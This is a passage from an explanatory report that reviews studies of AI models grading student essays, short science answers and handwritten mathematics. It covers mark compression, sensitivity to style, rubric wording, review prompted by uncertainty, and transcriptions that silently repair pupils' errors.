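The full rubric helped none of the models, and it raised Gemini's average error by about 1.3 marks. Claude and Gemini did best with no rubric, and GPT did best with the short list of boundaries. Giving the models the usual distribution of marks cut Claude's and Gemini's average error by about half a mark each. The warning against bunching helped none of the models and made Claude slightly less accurate. Gemini's accuracy varied most with the prompt. Its typical error, calculated to give large misses extra weight, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. The best prompt also seemed to differ between universities,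 but Cambridge contributed only 27 essays to that comparison, so some of the difference may be chance.

### How often the AI awarded the same class

The table shows the results for the three models' combined mark, an average that gave more weight to the more accurate models. The combined mark did no better than the best single model at each university, but which model was best varied between universities.

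| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Invigilated exams | Exams and coursework | Coursework |
| Essays tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Same degree class as the human mark | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Mean absolute error, in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation of the human marks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

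The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), a news article about the report, gives the match rate as about half. That is correct if the three universities count equally, but the rate across all the essays tested is 44%, because most of them came from Manchester.

The 44% figure slightly overstates how well the models graded. At Manchester Met, 36% of the essays had human marks in the 60s, so giving every essay an upper second would have matched the human class slightly more often than the AI did. At Cambridge, the same approach would have matched 53% of the time, compared with 63% for the AI. The models did detect some differences in quality at Manchester Met, where the rank correlation was 0.39, but not enough to sort essays into classes.

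Neither publication reports how often two human markers would have agreed on the class, because each essay has only one official mark. Corsi and colleagues compare their correlations with older research on psychology degrees, in which first and second markers correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units. The AI's correlation is inside that range at Cambridge, at the bottom of it at Nottingham and below it at Manchester.

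Those correlations give a rough estimate of how often two markers would put an essay in the same class. If the markers are equally strict and their marks follow a bell curve with Manchester's average and spread, they would agree on about 38% of essays at a correlation of 0.47 and about 72% at 0.93. The AI's 35% is therefore poor, but the least consistent pairs of human markers may be hardly better. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes a 1994 experiment in which 14 experienced psychology examiners marked the same six scripts. One essay got 85 from one examiner and 50 from another.

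### Exams, coursework and the gap between universities

The AI may have done better at Cambridge than at Manchester because all the Cambridge essays were exam answers and all the Manchester ones were coursework. The University of Cambridge article offers another explanation, that the range of grades was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester. In fact, the range was narrowest at Nottingham, where the AI did worse than at Cambridge on every measure in the table except average error.

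Corsi and colleagues tested whether the range of grades explained the gap in AI error between Manchester and Cambridge by calculating what the average errors would have been if both universities had awarded the same mix of grades. This removed only 0.4 marks of the 3.1-mark gap. The rest of the gap was between essays in the same grade band. Among essays that humans had marked in the 60s, the AI was off by 5.4 marks at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge.

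The type of assessment did not predict the size of the error within a university either. However, if the article describes the essays correctly, only Nottingham had both exams and coursework, so that test used a fairly small group. The differences between universities could also come from the assignments, the students' writing or the marking. If Manchester's human marks were less consistent, any second marker would match them less well, and the AI would look worse there even if it graded just as well. This cannot be checked with only one human mark per essay.

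### The best and worst essays

All three models compressed the scale at all three universities. The combined AI mark differed from the human mark as follows:

| Human mark | Average difference, AI minus human |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

For every ten extra marks the human examiner gave, the AI gave only about 2.7 more. OpRaise understates the gap when it says an essay with a human mark of 75 scores "several points lower" with the AI. The fitted line puts such an essay at about 64, in the upper second class.

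As with the school essays, a second human marker would also have given less extreme marks, on average, to essays the first had marked very high or very low. If the two markers' marks had the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.6, an essay first marked at 75 would get about 70 on average from the second marker. So perhaps five of the eleven lost marks would have been lost with a second human marker too. Imperfect agreement does not explain why the AI's marks were also less spread out, with a standard deviation between 46% and 83% of the human one, depending on the model and university.

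The average hardly shows any of this. Suppose the AI pulls every mark towards some central value c, keeping only a fraction b of the distance:

$$a = c + b(h - c).$$

The error on one essay is then (b − 1)(h − c), and the average error over a class is (b − 1)(h̄ − c), where h̄ is the average human mark. If the class average equals c, the average error is zero however small b is, because the marks added to weak essays cancel the marks taken from strong ones. In this study b was about 0.27, c about 60 and the average human mark about 63.5, so the predicted average error is −0.73 × 3.5, or about −2.6 marks. The observed average errors were between −2.3 and −2.7. But an essay marked 75 loses about 11 marks, and one marked 45 gains about 11. A department that only compared this year's average with last year's would notice little change.

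Rescaling corrected the marks in the worked example, where the AI had ranked the five essays almost perfectly, but it did not work for these essays. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7, but also stretching the marks to match the human spread raised the error to 7.6. Claude ranked the essays only moderately well, so stretching its marks by a factor of up to two also enlarged its misjudgements.

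Using three models did not help much because their errors tended to go in the same direction. All three marks were too high or all three too low on 63% of the essays, compared with the 19% expected if the errors were independent. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share a fault. Some of this pattern could equally come from faulty human marks, since all three models' marks would look too high on an essay that a lecturer had marked too harshly. The models clearly cause the pull towards the middle, but without a second human mark it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining shared error comes from them.

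The University of Cambridge article suggests having a person recheck essays where the AI and human marks differ widely. With raw marks, this would mostly pick out firsts and fails, because the human mark alone explains 62% to 69% of the variation in the models' errors. Comparing the AI's mark with the one the fitted line predicts from the human mark would work better.

### Style over substance?

The report behind the Cambridge article claims that AI marks are oversensitive to linguistic features, which is a narrower claim than the article's headline that AI rewards "style over substance". The researchers used software to extract 33 features from each essay, including length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity, linking words and writing errors. They then checked how closely each feature correlated with the human marks and with the AI marks.

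Human marks were reliably correlated with 5 of the 33 essay features, and the combined AI mark with 20. Range of vocabulary predicted the AI marks best, with a small to medium effect that came more from Gemini and Claude than from GPT. AI marks correlated more strongly than human marks with 29 of the features at Manchester and 27 at Cambridge, but only 14 at Nottingham.

At two of the three universities, AI marks followed the language of the essays more closely than human marks did. The study did not score the essays' substance separately, for example by rating the argument or checking the facts, so this result does not show that the models ignored the argument. It could have other explanations.

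One possible explanation is noise. A single human mark contains a good deal of chance, which weakens its correlation with everything. If two markers correlate at 0.5, a feature that would correlate at 0.20 with the average of a great many markers correlates at only about 0.14 with one of them. With 608 essays and 33 features to test, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.13 to pass the strictest threshold, so a modest loss can remove a feature from the human list. The AI's marks barely change between runs, and averaging three models removes some of their individual quirks. Noise can therefore account for part of the difference between the 5 features on the human list and the 20 on the AI list. But it would not reduce a real effect of vocabulary to almost nothing, and OpRaise describes the relationships with human marks as broadly negligible.

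Another possible explanation is that good language and good content go together. A student who knows more will usually write more in an exam, and an essay that connects its ideas needs linking words. An AI that judged only content would then still give marks that correlate with length and cohesion. Human marks should show the same correlations, though, so this explanation works only if those marks are noisy or the markers reward something else.

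To separate the effects of style and content, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. *Style over Substance?* (2026) makes this point about AI reviews of scientific papers, and rewrites papers in different styles under rules that protect their content, length and structure. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to student answers. Informal wording lowered essay scores by 1.9 points with a Llama model and 1.2 with a Qwen model. Phrasing typical of non-native speakers lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9 points, and grammar mistakes by 0.6 and 0.3. The changes mostly made no significant difference in mathematics and programming. This is more direct evidence that style alone can change an AI's essay marks, although it comes from other models, and human markers may well mark down a chatty essay too. Together with the German school stories, where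 spelling weighed more heavily in the models' overall judgement than in the teachers', it makes the Cambridge team's suspicion plausible.

### Fifty bioscience essays and two versions of ChatGPT

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) at Cardiff and Sheffield Hallam universities asked whether students could use ChatGPT to estimate their mark before handing work in. They selected 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a pool of 450 to cover a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, including content, organisation and presentation, and the overall mark was a weighted average of these.

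The researchers used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant through the ordinary website. When the study appeared in August 2026, GPT-4o was more than two years old and GPT-5.1 about nine months old. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 when the researchers submitted the paper.

Each model marked the essays under four conditions. The human average was 66.1, and the table shows how far the AI's average was from it. The last column shows how much smaller the standard deviation was for the AI's marks than for the human marks, averaged over the criteria.

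| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Loss of spread, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rubric only, essays marked separately | +1.2 | −3.6 | 2.9 and 3.5 |
| B: rubric only, all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 | 5.3 and 5.8 |
| C: rubric and human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 | 4.0 to 4.7 |
| D: rubric, human marks and written feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 | 4.0 to 4.7 |

Showing the models how humans had marked brought the averages down from the inflated level of condition B, but the models did no better than with the rubric alone, and their marks were more bunched than in condition A. Kay and colleagues call the gains modest and inconsistent. They speculate that marking everything in one chat inflated the marks because the model recalibrates as it goes. They used the same order of essays every time and did not make the simple check of whether marks drifted along the sequence.

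Averages also hid large errors on single essays. The AI's overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it, and either gap is enough to move a student by two degree classes. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported a gap of 40 marks on an essay, but that gap was on one criterion, organisation, where the differences ranged from −37 to +40. Errors on separate criteria partly cancel out in the overall mark, just as errors on separate essays do in a class average.

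As with the psychology essays, ChatGPT marked weak essays higher than humans did and strong essays lower, but the effect was more extreme. According to the fitted model, ChatGPT would give about 66 to a weak essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to an outstanding one with a human mark of 80. The model uses a single slope for all criteria and conditions, so some prompts may have worked better than this estimate. The researchers also chose essays by their human marks to include extremes, which makes it more likely that some of those marks were flukes.

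The Cambridge team's models were too harsh by two or three marks on average, while in the Cardiff study ChatGPT was too generous in six of the eight combinations of model and condition, with one more too close to call. The compression formula allows for both results, because the average error depends on where the model's central value lies relative to the class. In the Cardiff study, that value moved by several marks when only the chat set-up changed. It is therefore not safe to tell students that AI marks more generously than people.

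Kay and colleagues suspect that the rubric causes the models to compress marks, since words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" may mean little to a model that has not learned how a department uses them. They expect more concrete descriptions of each grade to help. The models compressed marks on the psychology essays even without a rubric, which is some evidence that the rubric is not the main cause, but nobody has yet tested more concrete descriptions on these essays.

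The human marks in this study are not very reliable either. In *Marking the markers* (Rutherford, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026), six Cardiff academics spent three days re-marking 25 essays, apparently from the same assignment, without seeing the original marks. Their overall marks for an essay often differed by ten or more, and their marks on single criteria sometimes differed by more than 20. They mostly agreed on an essay's strengths and weaknesses but disagreed on the mark it should get. After discussion they settled on a joint mark for each essay, which took about 45 minutes per essay. Kay and colleagues recommend using consensus marks like these as the reference score in future tests.

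## Short written answers and the wording of the rubric

The Cardiff researchers suspected that words such as "good" and "excellent" in an essay rubric give a model little guidance. Short answers make this easier to study. If a science question takes only a sentence or two to answer, the teacher can write down exactly which idea earns the mark, and researchers can change that wording and see how the scores change. The models also receive typed text, so handwriting does not complicate the results.

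### School science answers with and without a rubric

Xiaoming Zhai's group at the University of Georgia compared the two conditions directly in *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024). They used middle school pupils' answers to 12 science questions, mostly about physics. Human raters had already sorted the answers into two or three levels, such as "Beginning", "Developing" and "Proficient". The researchers took 100 answers per question, equal numbers at each level, and had a language model sort them again.

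The model was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that Mistral released in December 2023. It is far behind current models, and a Mixtral model also marked the German school stories almost at random. The percentages below are therefore a poor guide to what a 2026 model would score, but the comparison between conditions is more useful.

In some conditions Mixtral had to write its own rules for the question before grading. The middle column shows how well its rules matched the human ones. This score combines the share of Mixtral's rules that correspond to a human rule with the share of human rules that Mixtral found, and a perfect match scores 1.

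| Rules used for grading | Match with human rules | Answers put in the right level |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| Written by humans | 1 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's own, after seeing human rules for one other question | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's own, after seeing human rules for the 11 other questions | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus a holistic rubric for this question | 0.75 | 54.6% |
| The same, plus up to five graded answers instead of the holistic rubric | 0.35 | 48.4% |

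Without a rubric, Mixtral did no better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time on questions with three levels and half the time on questions with two. This is partly because the question doesn't show where the raters drew the line between "Developing" and "Proficient". Even with the human rules, Mixtral put half of the answers in the wrong level.

Wu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between how closely a set of rules matches the human-written set and how accurate the grading is, and conclude that rules closer to the human ones lead to better grading. The correlation is based on the six rows of the table, four of which have accuracies between 48% and 51%, so it mostly reflects the gap between having rules and having none. Mixtral's best set of rules beat the human-written set by four points. The researchers suspect that its wording suited the model better,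 but the difference could also be chance, because accuracy varied by about ten points from question to question.

The last row is surprising. Teachers often train new markers by showing them marked scripts, but Mixtral's rules became much less like the human ones when it was given graded answers. One question asked pupils to explain how their model (a drawing or description they had made) showed that heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. With the graded answers, Mixtral wrote rules that only required the pupil's model to show the water molecules, or their kinetic energy, before and after heating. Neither rule required pupils to say what happens to the molecules. The examples came with scores but no reasons, and the words "water molecules" and "kinetic energy" were probably the easiest things to find in the high-scoring answers.

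The University of Georgia's news article on the study attributes lower accuracy to such shortcuts. In the table, accuracy is only one point lower with them, at 48.4% instead of 49.4%. The likely reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that pupils who use the right words have usually understood the idea. Keyword rules can therefore look almost harmless in tests on pupils who are trying to answer the question, but they would fail once pupils learned that the words alone earn marks.

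### The right words and the wrong idea

Here are three invented answers to the question about heating water. The keyword rule, like one of Mixtral's rules, gives the mark if the answer describes the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating.

| Answer | Keyword rule | Rule about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| "Before heating, the water molecules have little kinetic energy. After heating they have more, so they swell up, have less room and move slower. That makes the temperature rise." | Mark | No mark |
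| "The kinetic energy of the molecules is different before and after heating, and the water gets warmer." | Mark | No mark |
| "The tiny bits of water zip around quicker when you heat the pan, and that's why it gets hotter." | No mark | Mark |

The first pupil uses every term from the textbook but believes that heated molecules slow down. The second may or may not know that they speed up. In the university's article, Zhai calls the error on answers like the second pupil's "over-inferring". When a pupil mentions a rise in temperature, the model credits an understanding of particle motion that a teacher could not infer from the text. The third pupil has the right idea but uses none of the vocabulary.

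The rule about the idea could read: *1 mark if the answer states that the molecules move faster when the water is heated. Accept everyday words. Do not infer this from a rise in temperature or from the term "kinetic energy". No mark if the answer also says that the molecules slow down.* The first sentence follows the pattern of the human-written rules in the Georgia study, one of which required pupils to say that air particles inside a heated ball move faster. The other sentences specify how much the grader should read into an answer, and a teacher marking their own class would hardly need to write them down. A second rule, for linking faster molecules to a higher temperature, would allow partial credit.

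A rule like this helps only if the model applies it properly, and Mixtral's 50% with human-written rules shows that it often did not. Deng and colleagues add that AI graders can change their scores when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning, which no rubric item can entirely prevent.

### Rewording a rubric item

A rubric rule can also be too strict. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a programming course for psychology students at the University of Amsterdam. One rubric item took off the full point if the student did not "explicitly" mention division by zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o often took off the point even when students had written some version of "you cannot divide by 0". After the team reworded the item so that students only had to explain or mention this "somehow",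 the share of answers to the question that got the wrong score fell from 45% to 14%.

The rewording probably explains much of that drop, but other things changed too. GPT-4o produced the first figure, while three newer, smaller models produced the second, and four people had re-marked the answers under the new wording. The team also tested the new item on the same course's answers that had exposed the fault. A rubric item that fits one year's answers may not cover how students phrase theirs the next year, so a proper test needs answers that weren't used in the rewriting.

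Zhao, Fowler and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Supported Grading and Rubric Refinement for Free Response Questions*, used disagreement between AI and human graders to find rubric items that needed rewriting. They worked in several computing courses with PrairieLearn, an online platform for homework and exams. The AI and a person each decided which items applied to an answer, and the instructors reviewed and clarified any item on which the two disagreed. They report that even experienced teachers struggle to write items that are both specific and easy to interpret. This method misses items that mislead the AI and the human in the same way.

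A language model can also rewrite the rubric. In *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, one model grades short answers, a second examines the errors and a third revises the guidelines. On two sets of short answers, the system graded more accurately than the methods it was compared with. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) tried a similar loop on essays. Each of five models revised its rubric over ten rounds, using ten essays at a time, and the researchers kept the version that did best on a validation set. On separate test essays, the new rubrics helped four of the five models on the ASAP school essays but only two on the TOEFL11 essays. Some rubrics that began as a single sentence asking for a rating from 1 to 6 ended up working better than one that people had written carefully.

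Refining a rubric can also slightly worsen the agreement between the AI and teaching assistants, as it did for a physics exam analysed in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024). The statistical checks used to guide the revision missed copying errors in the rubric and items worded only as "correctly explain", without an example of a correct explanation.

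Evidence on graded examples is just as mixed. Several studies that Wu and colleagues cite found that examples raise accuracy. But Korthals and colleagues removed model solutions from their prompts because the solutions sometimes drew the AI away from the rubric. At Notre Dame, a worked example made GPT-4o worse at marking middling physics answers. The choice of examples may matter. A common method is to look up past answers that resemble the new one, but *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) warns that measures of similarity often fail to separate correct reasoning from a misconception expressed in the same words. For the first pupil's answer about swelling molecules, this method would probably find good answers with full marks.

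### Grading the same answer many times

Even with a clear rubric, a model may give the same answer different scores on different runs. Korthals and colleagues use this variation to decide which answers a person should check, in a method they call SURE. The AI grades each answer 20 times. The predicted score is the most frequent one, and the certainty is the share of runs that gave it. If 12 runs give 0.5 points, five give 0.75 and three give 1, the predicted score is 0.5 and the certainty is 0.6. If the certainty is below a threshold, a person grades the answer and that score replaces the AI's.

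The team tried this on 130 questions, a mix of coding exercises and open questions, that 46 students had answered over five assignments. Each question was worth up to one point, in quarter-point steps. Three or four people graded every answer, and the researchers used the most common score as the reference. Three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and the open model gpt-oss-20b, also graded the answers. The researchers combined the three models' scores into an ensemble as well.

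They used the first assignment to choose a threshold, looking for the value that maximised

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

TP is the number of wrong scores the method sends to a person, FP the number of correct scores it sends unnecessarily, and FN the number of wrong scores it misses. The formula gives unnecessary checks and missed errors equal weight. A department more concerned about missed errors would set a higher threshold and have people check more scores. The median of the best thresholds was 0.7, and the team applied it unchanged to the other four assignments.

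On those four, the ensemble with human review had an estimated 93% chance of giving an answer the reference score. The human graders ranged from 91% to 95%. The three models used individually, also with review, reached 78%, 87% and 89%. Reviewing the ensemble's uncertain scores took 42% to 74% as long as grading everything by hand would have. The share of answers regraded may be smaller, because Korthals and colleagues measured the human work in minutes, blank answers count as zero minutes, and uncertain answers probably take longer to mark.

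They then repeated the test with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and two weaker models, with each model grading every answer seven times. The table shows how many of the 46 students got a course grade within the range the human graders would have given.

| Grader | One grading | Most frequent score | With human review | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 | 36 | 40 | 93–96% |
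| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 8 | 18 | 83–85% |
| Codestral 25.01 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 50–55% |
| All three together | – | 11 | 44 | 39–42% |

Repetition alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from human review. The ensemble went from 11 students to 44, but people did about 60% of the usual work. The test also favours review because the researchers simulated it by inserting a score that one of the human graders had already given, and those same graders had defined the range that counted as correct. For the same reason, the human graders' accuracy looks a little better than it would against an independent reference. When only three people graded an assignment and all gave different scores, all three scores counted as correct.

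With a certainty threshold of 0.7, one model in the ensemble that always gives a different score from the other two is enough to send an answer to a person. Three models grading seven times each produce 21 scores. If two models always agree and the third always differs, the most frequent score has 14 of the 21, a certainty of 0.67. Codestral was so inaccurate that it must often have given a different score when GPT-5 was right, which would explain why the most accurate procedure also saved the least time.

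### Why a stable score can be wrong

Repeated grading detects errors that vary from run to run. Suppose the AI's scores for an answer are off by a constant amount b, and also vary randomly around that level with standard deviation σ. The average squared error of the mean of n independent gradings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Averaging 20 gradings divides the second term by 20 and leaves the first unchanged. The spread of the scores gives information only about σ. If b is a quarter of a point and σ is close to zero, all 20 scores will be off by the same quarter of a point.

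The old rubric item about division by zero could easily have caused this, because a model that took "explicitly" literally would deduct the point on nearly every run, and the method would accept the score with high certainty. Korthals and colleagues found that wrong scores were often unanimous or nearly unanimous. On the four test assignments, the first ensemble's most frequent scores put one student 3.2 grade points below the human range on the Dutch ten-point scale. Review reduced the largest gap to 0.4, but only because the models had disagreed about enough of that student's answers.

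The team tried several ways to make the runs differ. Raising the randomness of GPT-4.1 nano's word choice improved its most frequent scores. Shuffling the rubric items and telling the models to be strict or lenient made no clear difference. Grading in six languages lowered accuracy, mostly for GPT-4.1 nano. Using different models worked better, because they do not all make the same mistakes. But they all read the same rubric, and the three models that marked the British psychology essays erred in the same direction on most of them.

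GPT-5's scores were so consistent that the method sent few of them to a person, and Korthals and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models might make human oversight unnecessary. Its grades were close to the human ones, with a median gap of 0.1 grade points and a maximum of 0.5 after review, but the grades of six of the 46 students remained outside the human range. The researchers also propose a stricter rule, which sends an answer to a person if even one score deviates, but this would still miss an error that GPT-5 made all seven times. To find such errors, someone has to regrade a sample of the answers that GPT-5 scored the same every time.

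## Finding mistakes in school pupils' handwritten mathematics

Marking mathematics consists largely of noticing mistakes. Almost any grader will give full marks to an entirely correct solution, as the four instructors at Notre Dame did for three solutions. Scripts with a dropped sign or a misused formula are harder to grade. An AI grader can give unearned marks by missing mistakes, or deduct marks wrongly by reporting mistakes that do not exist. Researchers have tested for both faults on school mathematics, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

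### Real pupils' work, right and wrong

In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026), Lucy, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models on American pupils' schoolwork. The DrawEduMath dataset contains 2,030 images of pupils' answers to 188 problems, from the first years of school to the end of high school. The pupils drew on a screen or photographed their paper, then submitted their work through ASSISTments, an online learning platform. About 85% of the images come from schools that receive federal money to support low-income pupils.

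Teachers described each image and wrote questions about it, and language models generated more questions from the descriptions, for about 56,000 in total. Most (79%) are only about what is on the page, such as how many triangles the pupil drew. Another 8.5% are about whether the work is right or what is wrong with it, and the rest are about the image itself. Three language models voted on whether each answer matched the teacher's. Two of the three were also among the models being tested, which is not ideal, but their judgments correlated with human ones at 0.81.

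The 11 models all date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. All of them described the page less accurately when the pupil had made a mistake. Among answers to the same problem, accuracy was lower for erroneous work than for correct work by between 5.9 percentage points (GPT-5) and 10.1 (Llama 4 Scout). For these questions the models only had to describe the work, not judge it, and a grader that gets the description wrong has little chance of giving the right mark.

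Pupils who make mistakes may also write less neatly. To test this, the lead author redrew 336 of the answers with a digital pen, keeping the pupils' layout. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between correct work and work with mistakes, before and after the redrawing.

| Model | Original images | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
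| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 | 7.3 |

The gap remained in all four models. Untidiness may still explain some of it, since Claude's gap shrank by two fifths. But with so few images, the size of each change is uncertain.

Lucy and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards answers that fit correct work. In one of their examples, the right solution used 9 squares to stand for cups of red paint. The pupil drew 12, but the model answered 9. Depending on the model, 29% to 35% of the wrong answers about erroneous work matched what most successful pupils had done. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would match by chance. If a question has only two plausible answers, a wrong answer about a pupil's mistake will often be the one that fits correct work. The explanation is still plausible, because developers train models mostly on correct mathematics.

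Every model did worst on questions about correctness. About half of these are yes/no questions about one part of the solution, such as whether the pupil put the decimal point in the right place. Some models scored close to 50% on these yes/no questions, which is what random guessing would achieve. The pupil had done the part correctly in 59% of cases, so a program that always answered "correct" would have scored 59%.

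Some models reported too many errors and others missed too many, and this could change between two versions from the same company, so a school that had learned to watch for one fault would have to check again after an upgrade. Giving the models a teacher's written description of the image improved their judgements of correctness, but these were still worse than their unaided answers to other questions, so misreading the image is only part of the problem.

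The consequences fall mainly on struggling pupils. Suppose a teacher has a model read 30 worksheets overnight and list who needs help. If the model treats work as correct by default, its report will be accurate for a pupil who got everything right, but it will overlook the mistake of the pupil who drew 12 squares. That pupil gets the mark and misses the extra lesson. The average accuracy for the whole class would barely fall, especially in a strong class where few pupils make mistakes.

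### Planted mistakes

Before real student work can be used to test an AI, someone has to decide what is wrong with it. Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, avoided this by adding the mistakes themselves. They collected 609 problems with correct solutions, mostly from textbooks for grades 7 to 12, and had GPT-4o make a specified change to each solution, usually producing several versions per problem. The researchers checked the changes, and then 43 people copied the solutions out by hand on different kinds of paper and photographed them with their phones. The resulting benchmark, FERMAT, has 2,244 solutions.

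| Type of change | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational error | 611 | Copying 45 from the question as 54 |
| Conceptual error | 609 | Using 2πr for the area of a circle |
| Presentation error | 429 | Giving a length in kilograms |
| Notation error | 255 | Writing × in place of + |
| Harmless change | 340 | Writing f(t) = t² in place of f(x) = x² |

Nine models had to say whether each solution contained an error, find the faulty line, and write a corrected solution. Plain accuracy is misleading for the first task because a model that called every solution wrong would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions a model flags and the share of the others it accepts. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

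The table gives results for five of the nine when they worked directly from the image. The columns on flagged solutions are calculated from the accuracy and balanced accuracy that Nath and colleagues report, so rounding could put them off by a point or two.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Faulty solutions flagged | Harmless solutions flagged | Error located | Solution corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
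| GPT-4o | 65% | 45% | 15% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63% | 50% | 24% | 43% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 88% | 78% | 44% | 56% |
| Pixtral 124B | 52% | 20% | 16% | 24% | 46% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 52% | 78% | 74% | 6% | 15% |

GPT-4o had the best balanced accuracy but missed more than half of the faulty solutions. GPT-4o mini caught most of them, but only because it flagged nearly every solution, often for the wrong reason.

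The better models corrected pupils' solutions far more often than they located the errors in them. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected 76% of solutions but located the error in only 43%. This is probably because a model can solve the problem afresh without noticing the pupil's mistake, and the evaluation accepted any valid method. The study's best correction rate, 77%, which Gemini reached when it transcribed the page first, is therefore a better measure of problem solving than of marking. When Gemini had to detect the error, then locate it, then correct it, its success rate fell to 50%, because errors it missed at the first step never reached the last.

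Some of the planted errors behind these figures would not lose a pupil marks in an ordinary classroom. Almost a quarter of the faulty solutions contain presentation errors, such as steps in an odd order or inconsistent terms, and a grader that ignores these may just be lenient. But telling GPT-4o what to look for raised its balanced accuracy only from 66% to 70%, even though the prompt named the exact type of change and included a worked example of it, which is more than any teacher could supply without marking the script first.

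Here too, handwriting was only part of the difficulty. On average, the models located errors slightly better in images of printed formulas than in the photographs. They did best when they received typed text and no image.

### From missed mistakes to compressed marks

The two error rates connect FERMAT with the score compression that appeared in essay marking. Suppose a solution has H steps worth one mark each, and the pupil gets h of them right. The AI wrongly rejects a share f of the right steps and overlooks the mistake in a share m of the wrong ones. On average, it gives

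$$a = (1 - f)\,h + m\,(H - h) = mH + (1 - m - f)\,h.$$

The slope, 1 − m − f, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. GPT-4o's rates on FERMAT (m = 0.55, f = 0.15) give a slope of 0.3. On a ten-step solution, a pupil who got two steps right would receive about 6 marks, and one who got nine right would receive about 8. A grader with a balanced accuracy of 50% would give both pupils the same mark on average. A slope of 0.9 requires a balanced accuracy of 95%.

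This calculation is rough, because Nath and colleagues tested whole solutions with one planted change, and a model may do better or worse at judging single steps. But it shows that an AI grader can compress the scale without preferring middling marks. It can do so by overlooking mistakes, which raises weak pupils' marks, or by inventing them, which lowers strong pupils' marks.

### Transcriptions that repair the mistake

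Transcribing a student's work before grading it can also remove the mistake. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) gives an example from a calculus quiz that asked for the limit of (x² − x − 6)/|x − 3| as x approaches 3 from above, which is 5. One student ended with the line 3 + 2 = 6. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini transcribed the page three times, and on the third run it silently corrected the sum.

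This example shows how that affects the mark. Only the final line comes from the student's quiz, and the earlier lines and the three-mark rubric are invented.

| Rubric item | Student's page | Repaired transcription |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise the numerator (1 mark) | (x − 3)(x + 2) | (x − 3)(x + 2) |
| Cancel x − 3 (1 mark) | x + 2 | x + 2 |
| State the correct limit (1 mark) | 3 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
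| **Mark** | **2 out of 3** | **3 out of 3** |

When transcription corrects a pupil's mistake, the model that scores the transcript makes no error of its own, and its justification will look sound to anyone who doesn't check the handwritten page. This over-correction raises the marks only of pupils who made mistakes, because there is nothing to correct in work that was already right.

Repairing a student's mistake barely lowers a transcript's score on the usual tests. BLEU, a common measure, counts how many short runs of symbols a transcript shares with a correct one. The repaired transcript above differs from the student's page in a single symbol, so it would score almost as well as a perfect copy. A transcript that misread the 6 as a b would get about the same score, although a teacher would spot the b at once.

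*When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (2026) introduces a score called PINK, in which a language model grades each transcript against a rubric, with an explicit penalty for student mistakes that the transcription has repaired. The researchers used it to compare 15 vision-language models on the FERMAT solutions, which suit this test because the planted mistakes are known. PINK ranked the models substantially differently from BLEU. GPT-4o was penalised heavily because it repaired so many mistakes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful. Human experts preferred PINK's scoring to BLEU's by 55.0% to 39.5%, a fairly modest margin for a score designed for this purpose.

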